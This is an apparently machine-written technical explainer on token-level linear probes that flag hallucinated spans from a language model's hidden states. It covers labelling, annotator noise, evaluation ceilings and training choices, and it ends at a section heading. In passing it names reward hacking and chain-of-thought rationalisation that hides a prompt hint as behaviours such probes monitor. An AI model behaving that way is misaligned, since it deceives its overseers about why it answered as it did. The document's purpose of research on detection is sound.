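# Token-by-token classifier probes on language-model activations: how they are built from span labels and where they fall short

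## What a pointwise probe is and why researchers use one

A pointwise probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes a language model's internal state at one token and returns a score for whether that token belongs to a stretch of text with some property, such as stating a fabricated fact. Most papers call it a "token-level probe"; "pointwise" describes the design and is not an established name.

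Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1871." The correct year is 1867. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a probe trained to find fabricated facts gives each token a score between 0 and 1. The scores below are made up, but a good probe's would look roughly like this:

| Token | Marie | Curie | was | born | in | Warsaw | in | 18 | 71 | . |
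|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.22 |

Warsaw and the century are correct, so strictly only "71" makes the sentence false. An annotator would probably still mark "1871", or even "in 1871", as one unit. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, "born in 2002", where the final "02" may be the only wrong token. A span is a run of consecutive tokens that an annotator has marked as showing the behaviour or as free of it.

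The property can in principle be anything that someone can mark in text. Hallucination is content that sounds plausible but is false, or that has no support in the source document the model is supposed to use. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that does well on a model's training objective but violates the designer's intent. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studies rationalisation, in which a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) argues for an answer that the prompt hinted at, without acknowledging the hint.

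### From hidden state to score

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 dimensions.

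The linear probe in Obeso and colleagues' work is the same as one in an earlier study, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*:

p_i = sigmoid(w · h_i + b)

Here h_i is the hidden state of token i at one chosen layer, w is a vector of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The product w · h_i multiplies each dimension of the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then maps the sum z = w · h_i + b to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 3 becomes about 0.95, and a sum of −3 becomes about 0.05. The 0.91 on "71" in the table corresponds to a sum of about 2.3. This is ordinary logistic regression with the hidden state as its input, and for Llama-3.3-70B it has 8,193 numbers to learn.

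The probe applies the same w and b to every token in every response. When it scores "71", it does not take the score or the hidden state of "18" as input. Shuffling the sentence's hidden states before scoring them would not change any state's score.

The probe is called pointwise because it reads one token's hidden state at a time, but that state can contain information from the whole preceding text. When the probe reads the hidden state of "71", attention has already mixed in information from "Curie", from "born" and from the user's question. CH-Wang and colleagues show this dependence in their notation by conditioning the probability for token i on the prompt and on every response token up to and including i.

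Some evidence suggests that this inherited context helps a probe that reads one token at a time. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) compared a small neural network applied to each token separately with larger classifiers that model the sequence of hidden states. On tokens after the first in a hallucinated span, the small network matched or beat the largest sequence classifier for all three language models tested. Finding where a span begins was harder for every classifier.

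In the usual left-to-right language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state can't draw on later ones. If the sentence had been "In 1871, Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the hidden state at "71" could carry nothing about Curie unless the prompt had already mentioned her, and a probe at that token would have little information to use.

Acting on a score requires a threshold. The recall of a detector is the share of positive cases (here, fabricated items) that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so researchers often report recall at a fixed false positive rate, commonly 10%. They also report the AUC (area under the curve), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so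 0.5 is chance. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many positive cases. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B has an AUC of 0.87 on long factual answers, but it catches about 65% of the fabricated entities at a 10% false positive rate.

### One score per token, per span or per response

Researchers also build probes that give no verdict on individual tokens, and the literature does not always keep the designs apart.

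CH-Wang et al. and Obeso et al. train classifiers to score each token. *CORTEX* (2026), a detector for answers based on retrieved documents, does the same but then smooths the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to agree.

A probe can instead classify a whole span at once. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one probe finds the boundaries of each entity, such as a name or a date, by predicting whether a token belongs to the same entity as the token before it. Another probe then classifies the extracted entity as hallucinated or not.

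Other probes give a single score for the entire response or conversation. The linear baseline in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) applies the formula above to one hidden state, taken either before the model starts its answer or near the end of it. Others combine all the tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses probes to look for prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. Its simplest baseline averages w · h_i over every token in the prompt. Wilhelm and colleagues compute a reward-hacking probability for each token at each of several layers, then average them all into one decision per response.

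An averaging probe uses almost the same arithmetic as a pointwise one. The average of w · h_i over the tokens equals w applied to the average hidden state, and researchers can still print the per-token terms and colour the text with them. The two probes differ in their labels. An averaging probe needs one judgement per response, and its training does not reward high scores on the right tokens.

The pointwise design seems to be one common design among several. Gupta and Buscaldi write that most prominent studies of hallucination from internal states reduce the task to classifying isolated tokens, but their own review of related work lists several detectors that make one prediction per response. Outside hallucination, the detectors in the monitoring papers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI also make one prediction per response.

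### From measuring instrument to detector

Linear probes were first used to study networks rather than to monitor them. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied image classifiers by training a separate linear classifier at each layer to predict the image's class from that layer's features alone. They then compared the probes' errors. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. They compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout the network and stressed that probing must not change the network, so no training signal passes from the probe back into the model.

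They used probes to test whether a given layer contained information about some factor in a form that a linear classifier could use. A hallucination detector uses the same mathematics, but its labels describe the text the model is producing, and its users care more about individual predictions than about what the average error reveals about a particular layer.

CH-Wang and colleagues did this token by token for Llama-2-13B. They had the model summarise news articles, continue conversations using a supplied fact and write restaurant descriptions from a list of attributes. Annotators marked the smallest spans that would need changing to make each response faithful to its source. CH-Wang and colleagues then trained a separate probe on the output of each attention and feed-forward step in the network. Under their definition, a true statement still counts as a hallucination if the source does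 not support it. Obeso and colleagues later used the same kind of probe to check claims about the world in long answers with no source document, and scaled it to a 70-billion-parameter model.

A high probe score shows that a token's hidden state resembles those of tokens that annotators marked as fabricated. The score alone does not establish that the model "knows" the text is wrong, or that what the probe detects affects what the model writes next.

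### Why researchers use them

The most practical reason to use a pointwise probe is that it can score a token before the model finishes the sentence. The hidden state of "71", for example, is available as soon as the model starts computing the next token. Obeso and colleagues built a demonstration system that stops and answers "I don't know" instead when any token's score passes a threshold. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest a milder response, in which the model backs up and regenerates the passage.

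The main alternatives to probes are slower. Fact-checking pipelines split a finished text into claims and look up evidence for each. According to Obeso and colleagues, a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. Semantic entropy, another common method, checks an answer by having the model answer the same question several times and measuring how far the answers differ in meaning.

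A probe also needs no second model, and in theory it adds very little computation. With 8,192 dimensions, computing w · h_i takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 16,000 operations per token. A forward pass (one run of the model's computation) takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations per token, which it has to perform anyway to write the text. The probe adds about one part in 8.5 million to that. Running a separate linear probe at each of the model's 80 layers would add about one part in 100,000.

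McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, report that probes on Llama-3.3-70B use about six orders of magnitude less compute than language models used as monitors. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost more than 10,000 times less than the language models they compared, and note that monitoring every interaction with a second model of similar capability could double the total cost. Both groups score whole conversations or prompts, but token-by-token probes save compute for the same reason, because the hidden states they read already exist.

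Operation counts somewhat understate a probe's overhead, since moving data also takes time. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) timed several setups on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model alone took 26.4 milliseconds per prompt. Adding their lightest probe, which pools over all tokens and layers and has only about 3,000 parameters, raised this by 12%, to 29.7 milliseconds. Running Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, before the main model raised it to 123.2 milliseconds and more than tripled peak memory. Each run produced only one token of output, so these figures measure the overhead of screening a prompt, and a single-layer pointwise probe processes less data than theirs did. Still, 12% is far more than "one part in 8.5 million". Obeso and colleagues call their own overhead "negligible", which is probably fair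 for a linear probe if it is well engineered.

The compute saving disappears if the probe reads hidden states from a different model than the one writing the text, because that second model has to process the whole response just to produce them.

Token labels also provide many training examples from a modest number of responses, although the labels of neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated. RAGTruth, a dataset of model answers with marked hallucination spans, has 17,790 responses, and *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 2.3 million labelled tokens in them, around 130 per response. In the same data, a token has a 90% chance of being hallucinated if the previous token was hallucinated, compared with 0.6% if the previous token was faithful. The dataset contains 13,277 hallucinated spans with an average length of 9.4 tokens, which makes about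 125,000 positive tokens. The number of spans seems a better measure than the number of tokens of how many examples of hallucination a probe can learn from.

Fitting a plain logistic regression probe is easy because the problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Standard software can fit it. Tillman and Mossing (2025) train all the linear probes in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* with the logistic regression routine from scikit-learn, a Python library. The guarantee no longer holds when researchers score a fabricated span by its highest-scoring token during training, or train extra weights inside the language model together with the probe.

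A pointwise probe also shows where in a response the likely errors are. If one drug name in a four-paragraph medical answer gets a high score, the reader knows what to look up, whereas a single score of 0.8 for the whole answer gives them reason to distrust all of it. In long answers, where true and false statements appear together, this may matter more than the computational savings. It is also the only advantage that a probe with one score per response cannot match.

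### What they cost

Running a probe requires access to the model's hidden states. The company serving a model has that access, as does anyone running an open model on their own hardware. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that customers using a closed model through a text-only interface do not.

A probe also requires labelled data, because you can't tell from a raw hidden state which of its 8,192 dimensions matter. Tillman and Mossing warn that the amount needed may be substantial. By contrast, someone who wants to monitor for harassment can ask a language model whether a passage contains any, without training examples. The probe's training examples also have to resemble the data it will be used on. CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on one of their three tasks transferred poorly to the others.

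The amount of labelled data varies a good deal. McKenzie and colleagues improved a probe already trained on synthetic conversations by adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used, but each label was a single judgement on a whole text. Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 responses and used a language model with web search to check the entities in the long ones. To train a pointwise probe, a person or a model has to mark which tokens a label applies to, rather than only label the whole response.

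## Turning an annotated behaviour into token labels

The training set for a pointwise probe consists of hidden states, each labelled 0 or 1. People or language models annotate the text rather than the hidden states, and a script converts their annotations into one label per token. This conversion involves several choices, each of which affects what the probe learns to detect.

### From text to labels

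Researchers first need text that contains the behaviour. Obeso and colleagues wanted long answers full of checkable facts, so they ended each prompt by asking for as many names, numbers, dates and places as possible. They started with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and added about ten times as many on specialised topics, notable people, research citations and American court cases. They used only famous court cases because models often refused to answer about obscure ones, and a refusal gives the probe little to learn from. CH-Wang and colleagues instead varied the number of worked examples in their prompts until Llama-2-13B produced a usable mix of faithful and unfaithful responses.

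CH-Wang and colleagues' natural responses are on-policy, meaning that the model they probe also wrote them. Obeso and colleagues trained their Llama-3.3-70B probe on roughly 25,000 responses, about 9,000 from that model and the rest from four others.

Researchers can also plant errors. For part of their data, CH-Wang and colleagues left correct responses alone and changed the source facts so that the responses no longer matched them. They had ChatGPT draft some of these changes, but had to correct so many by hand that they call the workflow inefficient. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, argue that planting errors gives only an illusion of control over the labels, because a model told to hallucinate may not do it, and the supposedly clean examples may contain natural errors. Probes trained on planted errors also tend to do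 worse on natural ones.

Next, an annotator marks spans and judges them, in two separate decisions. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1871", the annotator has to pick out "Warsaw" and "1871" as things worth checking, then decide that only the year is wrong. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked only the faulty spans, so leaving text unmarked meant they had found no fault in it. Obeso and colleagues' annotator marked both true and false items and left a good deal of text unjudged.

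A span label is the judgement attached to a span, and for training, every token in the span receives a copy of it. This can produce odd token labels. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on detectors that read attention patterns, discusses a restaurant whose listed hours vary by day, with none on Monday. Llama-2-7B wrote that it was open "Monday through Sunday from 17:00 to 22:00". RAGTruth's annotators marked the claim as hallucinated, so "Sunday" became a positive token. But the restaurant is open on Sundays, from 17:00 to 21:00. "Sunday" is wrong only as the end of an invented range, yet a probe trained on this example is trained to score it as highly as "Monday".

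Annotations usually arrive as quoted strings or character positions, which must be matched to tokens. The string "1871" covers characters 35 to 38 of the Curie sentence, and the tokeniser in the earlier example splits it into "18" and "71". A simple rule labels a token positive if any of its characters falls inside the span. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025) describes two common ways to label a word that splits into several tokens: copy the label to every token, or label only the first and leave the others out of the training loss. The second would work poorly for wrong dates, because the loss would exclude "71", the token that contains the error.

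Here is how the Curie sentence would look under different choices:

| Labelling choice | Marie | Curie | was | born | in | Warsaw | in | 18 | 71 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span "1871" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Span "in 1871" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Span "1871", first piece only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | left out | 0 |
| One judgement for the whole sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

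Gupta and Buscaldi use three labels instead of two. They take existing span annotations and label the first token of a hallucinated span separately, as the onset.

When a language model does the annotating, it may quote text that isn't in the response. Obeso and colleagues' annotator sometimes did this, for example by correcting the size of Accel Partners' investment in Facebook when the response never mentioned Accel Partners. They therefore search the response for each quoted span and discard any that they can't match exactly. This removes invented spans but doesn't fix wrong judgements about real ones.

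Obeso and colleagues label all background tokens, those outside every annotated span, as 0. Most are harmless words such as "was" and "the", but if the annotator overlooks a fabricated detail, its tokens are also labelled 0 and the probe learns to score them low. To reduce the effect of these missed annotations, Obeso and colleagues give tokens inside annotated spans ten times the weight of background tokens in training.

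Another option is to train only on the tokens of the answer. The comments under *Try training token-level probes*, a forum post about a short research sprint, discuss an earlier study that did this. The post's author expects such a probe to give high scores to many irrelevant tokens because it wasn't trained on ordinary tokens. Someone would also have to locate the answer before using the probe.

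### Human annotators

CH-Wang and colleagues started with a pilot in which 17 annotators labelled 50 examples per task. They looked for common mistakes, rewrote the guidelines, and then had three annotators label every example in the full dataset. A token counts as hallucinated if at least two of the three put it inside a marked span. The dataset covers about 10,600 natural responses, plus the planted errors.

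The guidelines give examples of how small a marked span should be. If a summary describes a 34-year-old skier as "now in his twenties", the annotator marks only "twenties". If it states he broke the record "more than twice" when he broke it exactly twice, the annotator marks "more than".

Minimal spans are precise, but they can label tokens that come before the error is detectable. If the summary had continued "more than once", it would have been true, and the hidden states at "more" and "than" would have been the same. One rule for the dialogue task guarantees such conflicts. In one example, the topic is bowling and the supplied fact is that three consecutive strikes are called a turkey. If the whole reply is "yea it is pretty hard", annotators mark all of it because it uses none of the supplied information. If the reply goes on to make a claim about turkeys, they leave the same opening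 words unmarked. A classifier that uses the hidden states at those words can't get both cases right and can at best estimate how often a reply that starts this way stops there.

The annotators also disagreed with one another. CH-Wang and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.39 for news summaries, 0.50 for dialogue and 0.55 for restaurant descriptions. About 28% of the summaries contain a hallucination, and two people guessing independently at that rate would agree about 60% of the time. A kappa of 0.39 means that the annotators agreed around 75% of the time. These scores measure agreement on whether a response contains any hallucination, which is easier to judge than where the hallucination is.

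CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators generally picked out the same mistake but drew its boundaries differently. For a restaurant wrongly described as "high rated", one annotator marked both words and another marked only "high". The two-of-three vote settles such cases, but it hides the disagreement by giving a token that two annotators marked the same label as one that all three marked.

To see how well another person could reproduce the labels, CH-Wang and colleagues hired another professional annotator, who could study the training annotations and did a practice round with feedback. They scored the annotator's spans by F1, which combines the share of hallucinated text found with the share of flagged text that was right, and gave partial credit for overlapping spans. The annotator scored 0.84 for dialogue, 0.56 for restaurant descriptions and 0.40 for news summaries, where the best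 probe scored higher. The annotator may have missed errors in the summaries, since checking one means reading a whole article. But the probe may also have scored higher because it fit some of the labeling habits of the three people who made the original annotations.

### A language model with web search

Human checking is slow, and checking claims about the world takes longer than comparing a summary with one article. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to do the checking. They prompted it to find people, organisations, locations, dates, quantities and citations, extract the minimal text for each, and search for evidence. The model then labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information".

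Obeso and colleagues treat "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, so the positive class includes both false claims and claims the search didn't confirm. A true fact about a minor chemist becomes a positive example if the search doesn't find it. In their prompt, they make this more likely by instructing the annotator to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure claims and not to guess. They also instruct it to overlook small technicalities, so some minor errors are probably labelled as supported.

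For short trivia answers they used a cleaner method. They sampled five answers to each question, had a language model compare them with the known answer, and kept only the questions on which all five were right or all five were wrong. They then labelled the span containing the answer. This produces reliable labels, but it removes the questions that the model gets right only some of the time, which are presumably the hardest for a detector.

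Entities, such as names, dates and citations, are easier to label token by token than claims, although it is claims that are true or false. Fact-checking pipelines work with claims, but they rewrite each one as a standalone sentence, which no longer corresponds to particular tokens in the response. A claim also isn't complete until its sentence is nearly over, whereas an entity has fairly clear boundaries and a system can check it as soon as it appears. Obeso and colleagues argue that little is lost by labelling entities instead of claims, because a false claim typically contains a fabricated or misused entity.

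"Misused" covers many cases, including real entities that are wrong in context. For example, 1871 is a real year, but it is wrong as Curie's year of birth. The annotation prompt therefore requires an entity to be correct in the context of its sentence, not merely to exist.

The approach works less well for relational errors, where every entity is real but the connection between them is false. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize together with her husband Pierre" is false because she won the 1911 prize alone and shared the 1903 prize with Pierre. An annotator could mark "1911", since changing it to 1903 makes the sentence true, or "together with her husband Pierre". If the annotator marks "1911", the probe has to give a high score at a point where everything written so far is correct.

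In practice, the annotator often marks a longer phrase in such cases. The spans that Obeso and colleagues list include "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" and a clause about a treaty that the Senate never ratified because of one senator's opposition. Most spans are short, with a median of 5 tokens and a 90th percentile of 13, and the researchers found that the long ones often come from relational errors. The dataset therefore includes some errors that entity-only labelling would miss, but it also labels many tokens as positive that aren't themselves wrong. Their training loss partly compensates for over-long spans. If the annotator doesn't mark a relational error, its tokens get label 0, like the rest of the background.

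### How much noise the audits imply

Obeso and colleagues audited these labels in several ways. In one audit, a person independently checked 50 marked spans and agreed with the model on 84% of them. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%. The check covered only spans the model had marked, so it can't reveal errors the model overlooked.

In a larger audit, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages as conversation and then insert subtle mistakes at recorded locations. Across 100 passages with 904 mistakes, the annotation pipeline caught 729, or 80.6%. Of the spans it marked in unaltered text, it wrongly flagged 15.8% as mistakes. They think real performance may be worse, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

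Most entities in a typical answer are true, so even at these rates the pipeline produces many false positives. Suppose a set of responses contains 1,000 entities, 200 of them false. The pipeline would flag 161 of the false entities and 126 of the 800 true ones, so only 56% of its 287 positive labels would be correct.

The same noise limits the AUC of even a perfect detector. Such a detector would give every false entity a score of 1 and every true entity a score of 0. If the 39 missed errors are labelled "supported", it would rank an entity with a positive label above one with a negative label in 53% of pairs, tie them in 45% and rank the positive one lower in 2%. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.75.

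That figure is probably a little too low. Whenever a marked span coincided with a planted mistake, the pipeline labelled it correctly, in all 729 cases. The other 175 mistakes therefore seem to be ones that it never marked, rather than ones it marked and judged to be true. Since Obeso and colleagues evaluate their probes only on marked entities, such errors would drop out of the test instead of counting against the detector. This raises the ceiling to 0.78. The ceiling also depends on the assumed share of false entities:

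| Entities that are truly false | Positive labels that are correct | Highest AUC for a perfect detector, missed errors labelled "supported" | Highest AUC for a perfect detector, missed errors left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 56% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 35% | 73% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 84% | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Yet the linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B reaches an AUC of 0.87, and a LoRA probe, which is trained together with small weight matrices added inside the language model, reaches 0.90. A perfect detector could reach 0.90 on these labels only if about 45% of the entities were false and every missed error were excluded. The prompts were meant to elicit hallucinations, so that many false entities is possible, but the probes are presumably far from perfect. Either the audit's error rates don't apply to natural responses, or the probes have also learned to predict the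 annotator's mistakes.

A probe could easily learn the annotator's mistakes. If the annotator tends to flag obscure but true facts, and the language model's hidden states differ between obscure and familiar facts, the probe can raise its measured AUC by scoring obscurity. Such errors are systematic because they depend on what the text is about. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of noise, unlike random noise, significantly hinders hallucination detectors. With enough examples, a probe can average out random mistakes, but more data reinforces systematic ones.

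Obeso and colleagues also relabelled 224 test responses with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model. The AUCs rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.923 for the probe on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the one on Llama-3.3-70B. If the probes had learned Claude Sonnet's quirks, their scores should have fallen. But the two annotators come from the same company and are likely to make some of the same mistakes on obscure facts, which this check can't detect. A larger human audit of natural responses would be more informative, particularly if it also looked for errors in the unmarked text.

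The annotation was expensive, so Obeso and colleagues released their data. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trains token-level probes on labels from this pipeline, which it describes as high-quality. Any systematic errors in the labels carry over to those probes too.

### Labels inherited from the whole response

The option that takes the least annotation work is to have a person, a model or a script judge the whole response without marking spans. Every token then gets that one label.

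Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FACTCHECKMATE*, ask a model a question, compare its answer with the reference answer by exact match, and label the associated hidden states as factual or nonfactual. They then pool the hidden states into a single vector, so they need only one label per answer. Exact matching is crude. By their own account, if the reference answer is "May 2024", it treats "May" and "2025" as equally wrong.

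Whole-response judgements have an advantage in accuracy. *HIVE* (2026), which detects hallucinations in diffusion models, a different family of language models, includes a human audit of 120 automatically labelled examples. The automatic labels for whether an answer was correct matched the final human judgement 92.5% of the time, compared with 78.3% for labels of the type of hallucination. The latter labels describe a hallucination's type rather than its location, but marking exact spans is probably also harder than judging whether an answer is correct.

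Problems arise when researchers copy the judgement to each token and train a pointwise probe on the result. *Try training token-level probes* compares this approach with precise labels in a small experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence ending in "London". Claude 3.5 Haiku then marked the false tokens in some of the incorrect answers. The logistic regression probes use one layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, and were trained in four ways: on the average hidden state of each statement, on its last token, on every token with the statement's label, and on every token with its own label.

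The probes trained on the average and on the last token classified statements about equally well, while the one trained with inherited labels did badly. The probe trained with precise labels highlighted mostly the false words. It also classified whole statements better than the averaging probe, although it was trained on only 114 statements and the averaging probe on more than 600.

This result is tentative. The author used the test set to choose a training setting and lightly cherry-picked the displayed examples. The comparison on whole statements used different test data for the two probes. Qwen did not write the text, and the probe did not immediately generalise to statements in another format. Haiku also made labelling errors, skipping tokens in about 10% of the answers and marking nothing as false in about 30%. The author discarded all of these answers, which was possible only because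 every answer was known in advance to contain an error.

The poor result for inherited labels is also partly due to identical tokens receiving opposite labels. For example, "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is" appears in both the correct and the incorrect answer. Its tokens have identical hidden states in both, but they are labelled 0 in one and 1 in the other. The best score a probe can give each token is therefore 0.5, and a probe that does this will look inaccurate when the test also uses inherited labels.

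Suppose researchers collect traces (complete records of a model's output) of 1,000 tokens each. Half the traces are positive, and in each positive trace 50 tokens show the behaviour. The other 950 are neutral but inherit the label 1. Each negative trace contains 1,000 neutral tokens labelled 0. If nothing in the hidden states distinguishes the neutral tokens in positive traces from those in negative traces, an ideal classifier gives them all a score of 950/1,950, or about 0.49. The tokens that show the behaviour score 1 because they occur only in positive traces.

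So an ideal classifier would still rank the right tokens highest, but training rewards it very little for doing so. Logistic regression minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A classifier with no information scores every token 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.693. One that detects the behaviour perfectly, but uses nothing else, lowers this only to 0.676, because it still scores the other 97.5% of tokens 0.5. Suppose a feature unrelated to the behaviour, such as topic or writing style, shows up in every token of 60% of positive traces and 40% of negative ones. A classifier that uses only this weak correlation has a loss of 0.673, slightly lower than that of the classifier that detects the behaviour perfectly.

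Such correlations are easy to find. Alnuhait and colleagues used a small neural network to predict errors before the model starts to answer, based only on the hidden states of the question. On a set of search-engine questions, with Llama-2-7B, it predicted whether the answer would be wrong with 71.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that also used the answer reached 72.8%. A pointwise probe with inherited labels could therefore do almost as well by detecting hard questions, but it would then give high scores throughout the answer, without indicating which words are false.

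## Training the classifier: layer, loss and class weights

Once every token has a label, training a linear probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that best fit those labels. Researchers first choose which layer's hidden states to use as the probe's input. They then decide how to measure the fit, which isn't obvious when one label covers four tokens and only the last is wrong.

### Which layer to read

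CH-Wang and colleagues trained 80 probes on Llama-2-13B, two per layer, and kept the one that did best on validation data. Probe performance reached 95% of its peak as early as layer 4 of 40. It generally peaked between layers 10 and 20 and then declined, except on news summaries, where it rose again from layer 30 and peaked at the last layer.

This comparison is less informative about pointwise probes than it looks. CH-Wang and colleagues used probes that take a weighted average of hidden states across the response, and scored them on whole responses. Also, 95% of the peak is a low threshold. For dialogue, their best single-layer probe has an F1 of 0.93, but random guessing with a well-chosen bias gets 0.79, because 70% of the replies contain a hallucination. A probe at 95% of the peak would have an F1 of about 0.88, only two-thirds of the way from random guessing to the best probe.

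Obeso and colleagues read a much later layer by default, at 95% of the model's depth. Other work falls in between:

| Work | Model | What the probe reads | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | Weighted average over tokens | Best at 10–20 of 40 on most tasks |
| *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection* | Llama-3.1-8B | Each token | Best at 22 of 32 |
| Tillman and Mossing | A ChatGPT-4o snapshot | Last token of the text | Best at about 75% of depth |
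| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B | Each token | Default of 30 of 32 and 76 of 80 |

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, also report robust results from the middle layers of Gemma-2 models, using a linear probe on a model that reads text rather than writing it. The studies differ in task, model and type of probe, so their results don't really contradict one another, but they suggest that a layer depth chosen for one project can't safely be reused in another without checking.

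Alternatively, researchers can run a validation sweep, fitting one probe per layer and comparing the probes on held-out responses. This takes little computation, since a single forward pass produces the hidden states of every layer. Storage is the bigger problem. At two bytes per number, the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B take 1.3 megabytes per token across all 80 layers, so 25,000 responses of 500 tokens would need about 16 terabytes. Tillman and Mossing saved only several evenly spaced layers, which is probably enough if performance changes smoothly with depth.

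*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection* uses a more elaborate search, which starts with three random layers and then fits a statistical model to the results to choose five more. This takes 24 fewer training runs than testing every layer of a 32-layer model, but the difference hardly matters for a small probe. The search picked layer 29 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, so the numbering presumably counts the input embeddings as a layer, which would make layer 29 the last.

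A useful layer sweep tests the probe that will be deployed, on natural responses from the model it will monitor, and shows whether the differences between layers exceed the noise. CH-Wang and colleagues had 924 natural dialogue responses and set aside 10% for validation, which leaves about 92 responses for choosing among 80 probes. The probe that scores best on so small a set may do so by chance, and only a separate test set gives a fair estimate of its performance. They also combined all 80 linear probes in a second logistic regression, which improved span-level F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the exact layer may not have mattered much for their tasks.

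### Scaling, regularisation and splitting

Some dimensions of a hidden state have far larger values than others. A common remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation s, both computed on the training tokens only. This adds no computation when the probe runs, because w · ((h − μ)/s) + b is still linear in h, and μ and s can be absorbed into new values of w and b.

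Standardising matters most when researchers also regularise the probe, which discourages large weights. The usual method, L2 regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of squared weights. A dimension with small values needs a large weight to have much influence on the prediction, so without standardising, the penalty falls mostly on the dimensions with the smallest values, whether or not they are informative.

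Some regularisation is usually necessary because a hidden state has so many dimensions. With 8,192 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labels on up to 8,193 tokens, or about 16 responses of 500 tokens, unless the tokens' hidden states are affinely dependent. On a small dataset, an unregularised probe can get every training label right, including the annotator's mistakes. The loss then has no minimum, because doubling all the weights always reduces it further.

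Tillman and Mossing found that strong regularisation worked best. They set scikit-learn's C parameter, the inverse of regularisation strength, to 0.001 instead of the default 1. CH-Wang and colleagues used no regularisation penalty but stopped training when validation performance had not improved for ten passes through the data, which also keeps the weights from growing too large.

Training and test data should be split by prompt rather than by token. If "18" from "1871" is in the training set and "71" is in the test set, the probe has effectively been trained on the test example, because the two tokens share a label and most of their context. Splitting by response can cause the same problem when the model has answered a question several times, since it may repeat the same false date each time. Tillman and Mossing had 10,000 question-answer pairs from roughly 6,000 questions and put all the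 answers to a question in the same set.

Obeso and colleagues removed all their long-form test prompts before sampling training prompts. But they had generated many of those prompts in batches of 20 per topic, so the training set may contain other questions on a test prompt's topic. This doesn't seem to have inflated the results much, because the probes do equally well on a separate set of medical prompts they never trained on.

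For the short trivia questions, Obeso and colleagues kept each model's training and test questions separate, but they drew the questions for each model independently and then trained on responses from all the models together. A test question for the 70-billion-parameter model could therefore have appeared in training with an answer from the 8-billion-parameter model. The overlap is probably small, but it makes the trivia scores slightly less trustworthy than the long-form ones.

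### The token-wise loss

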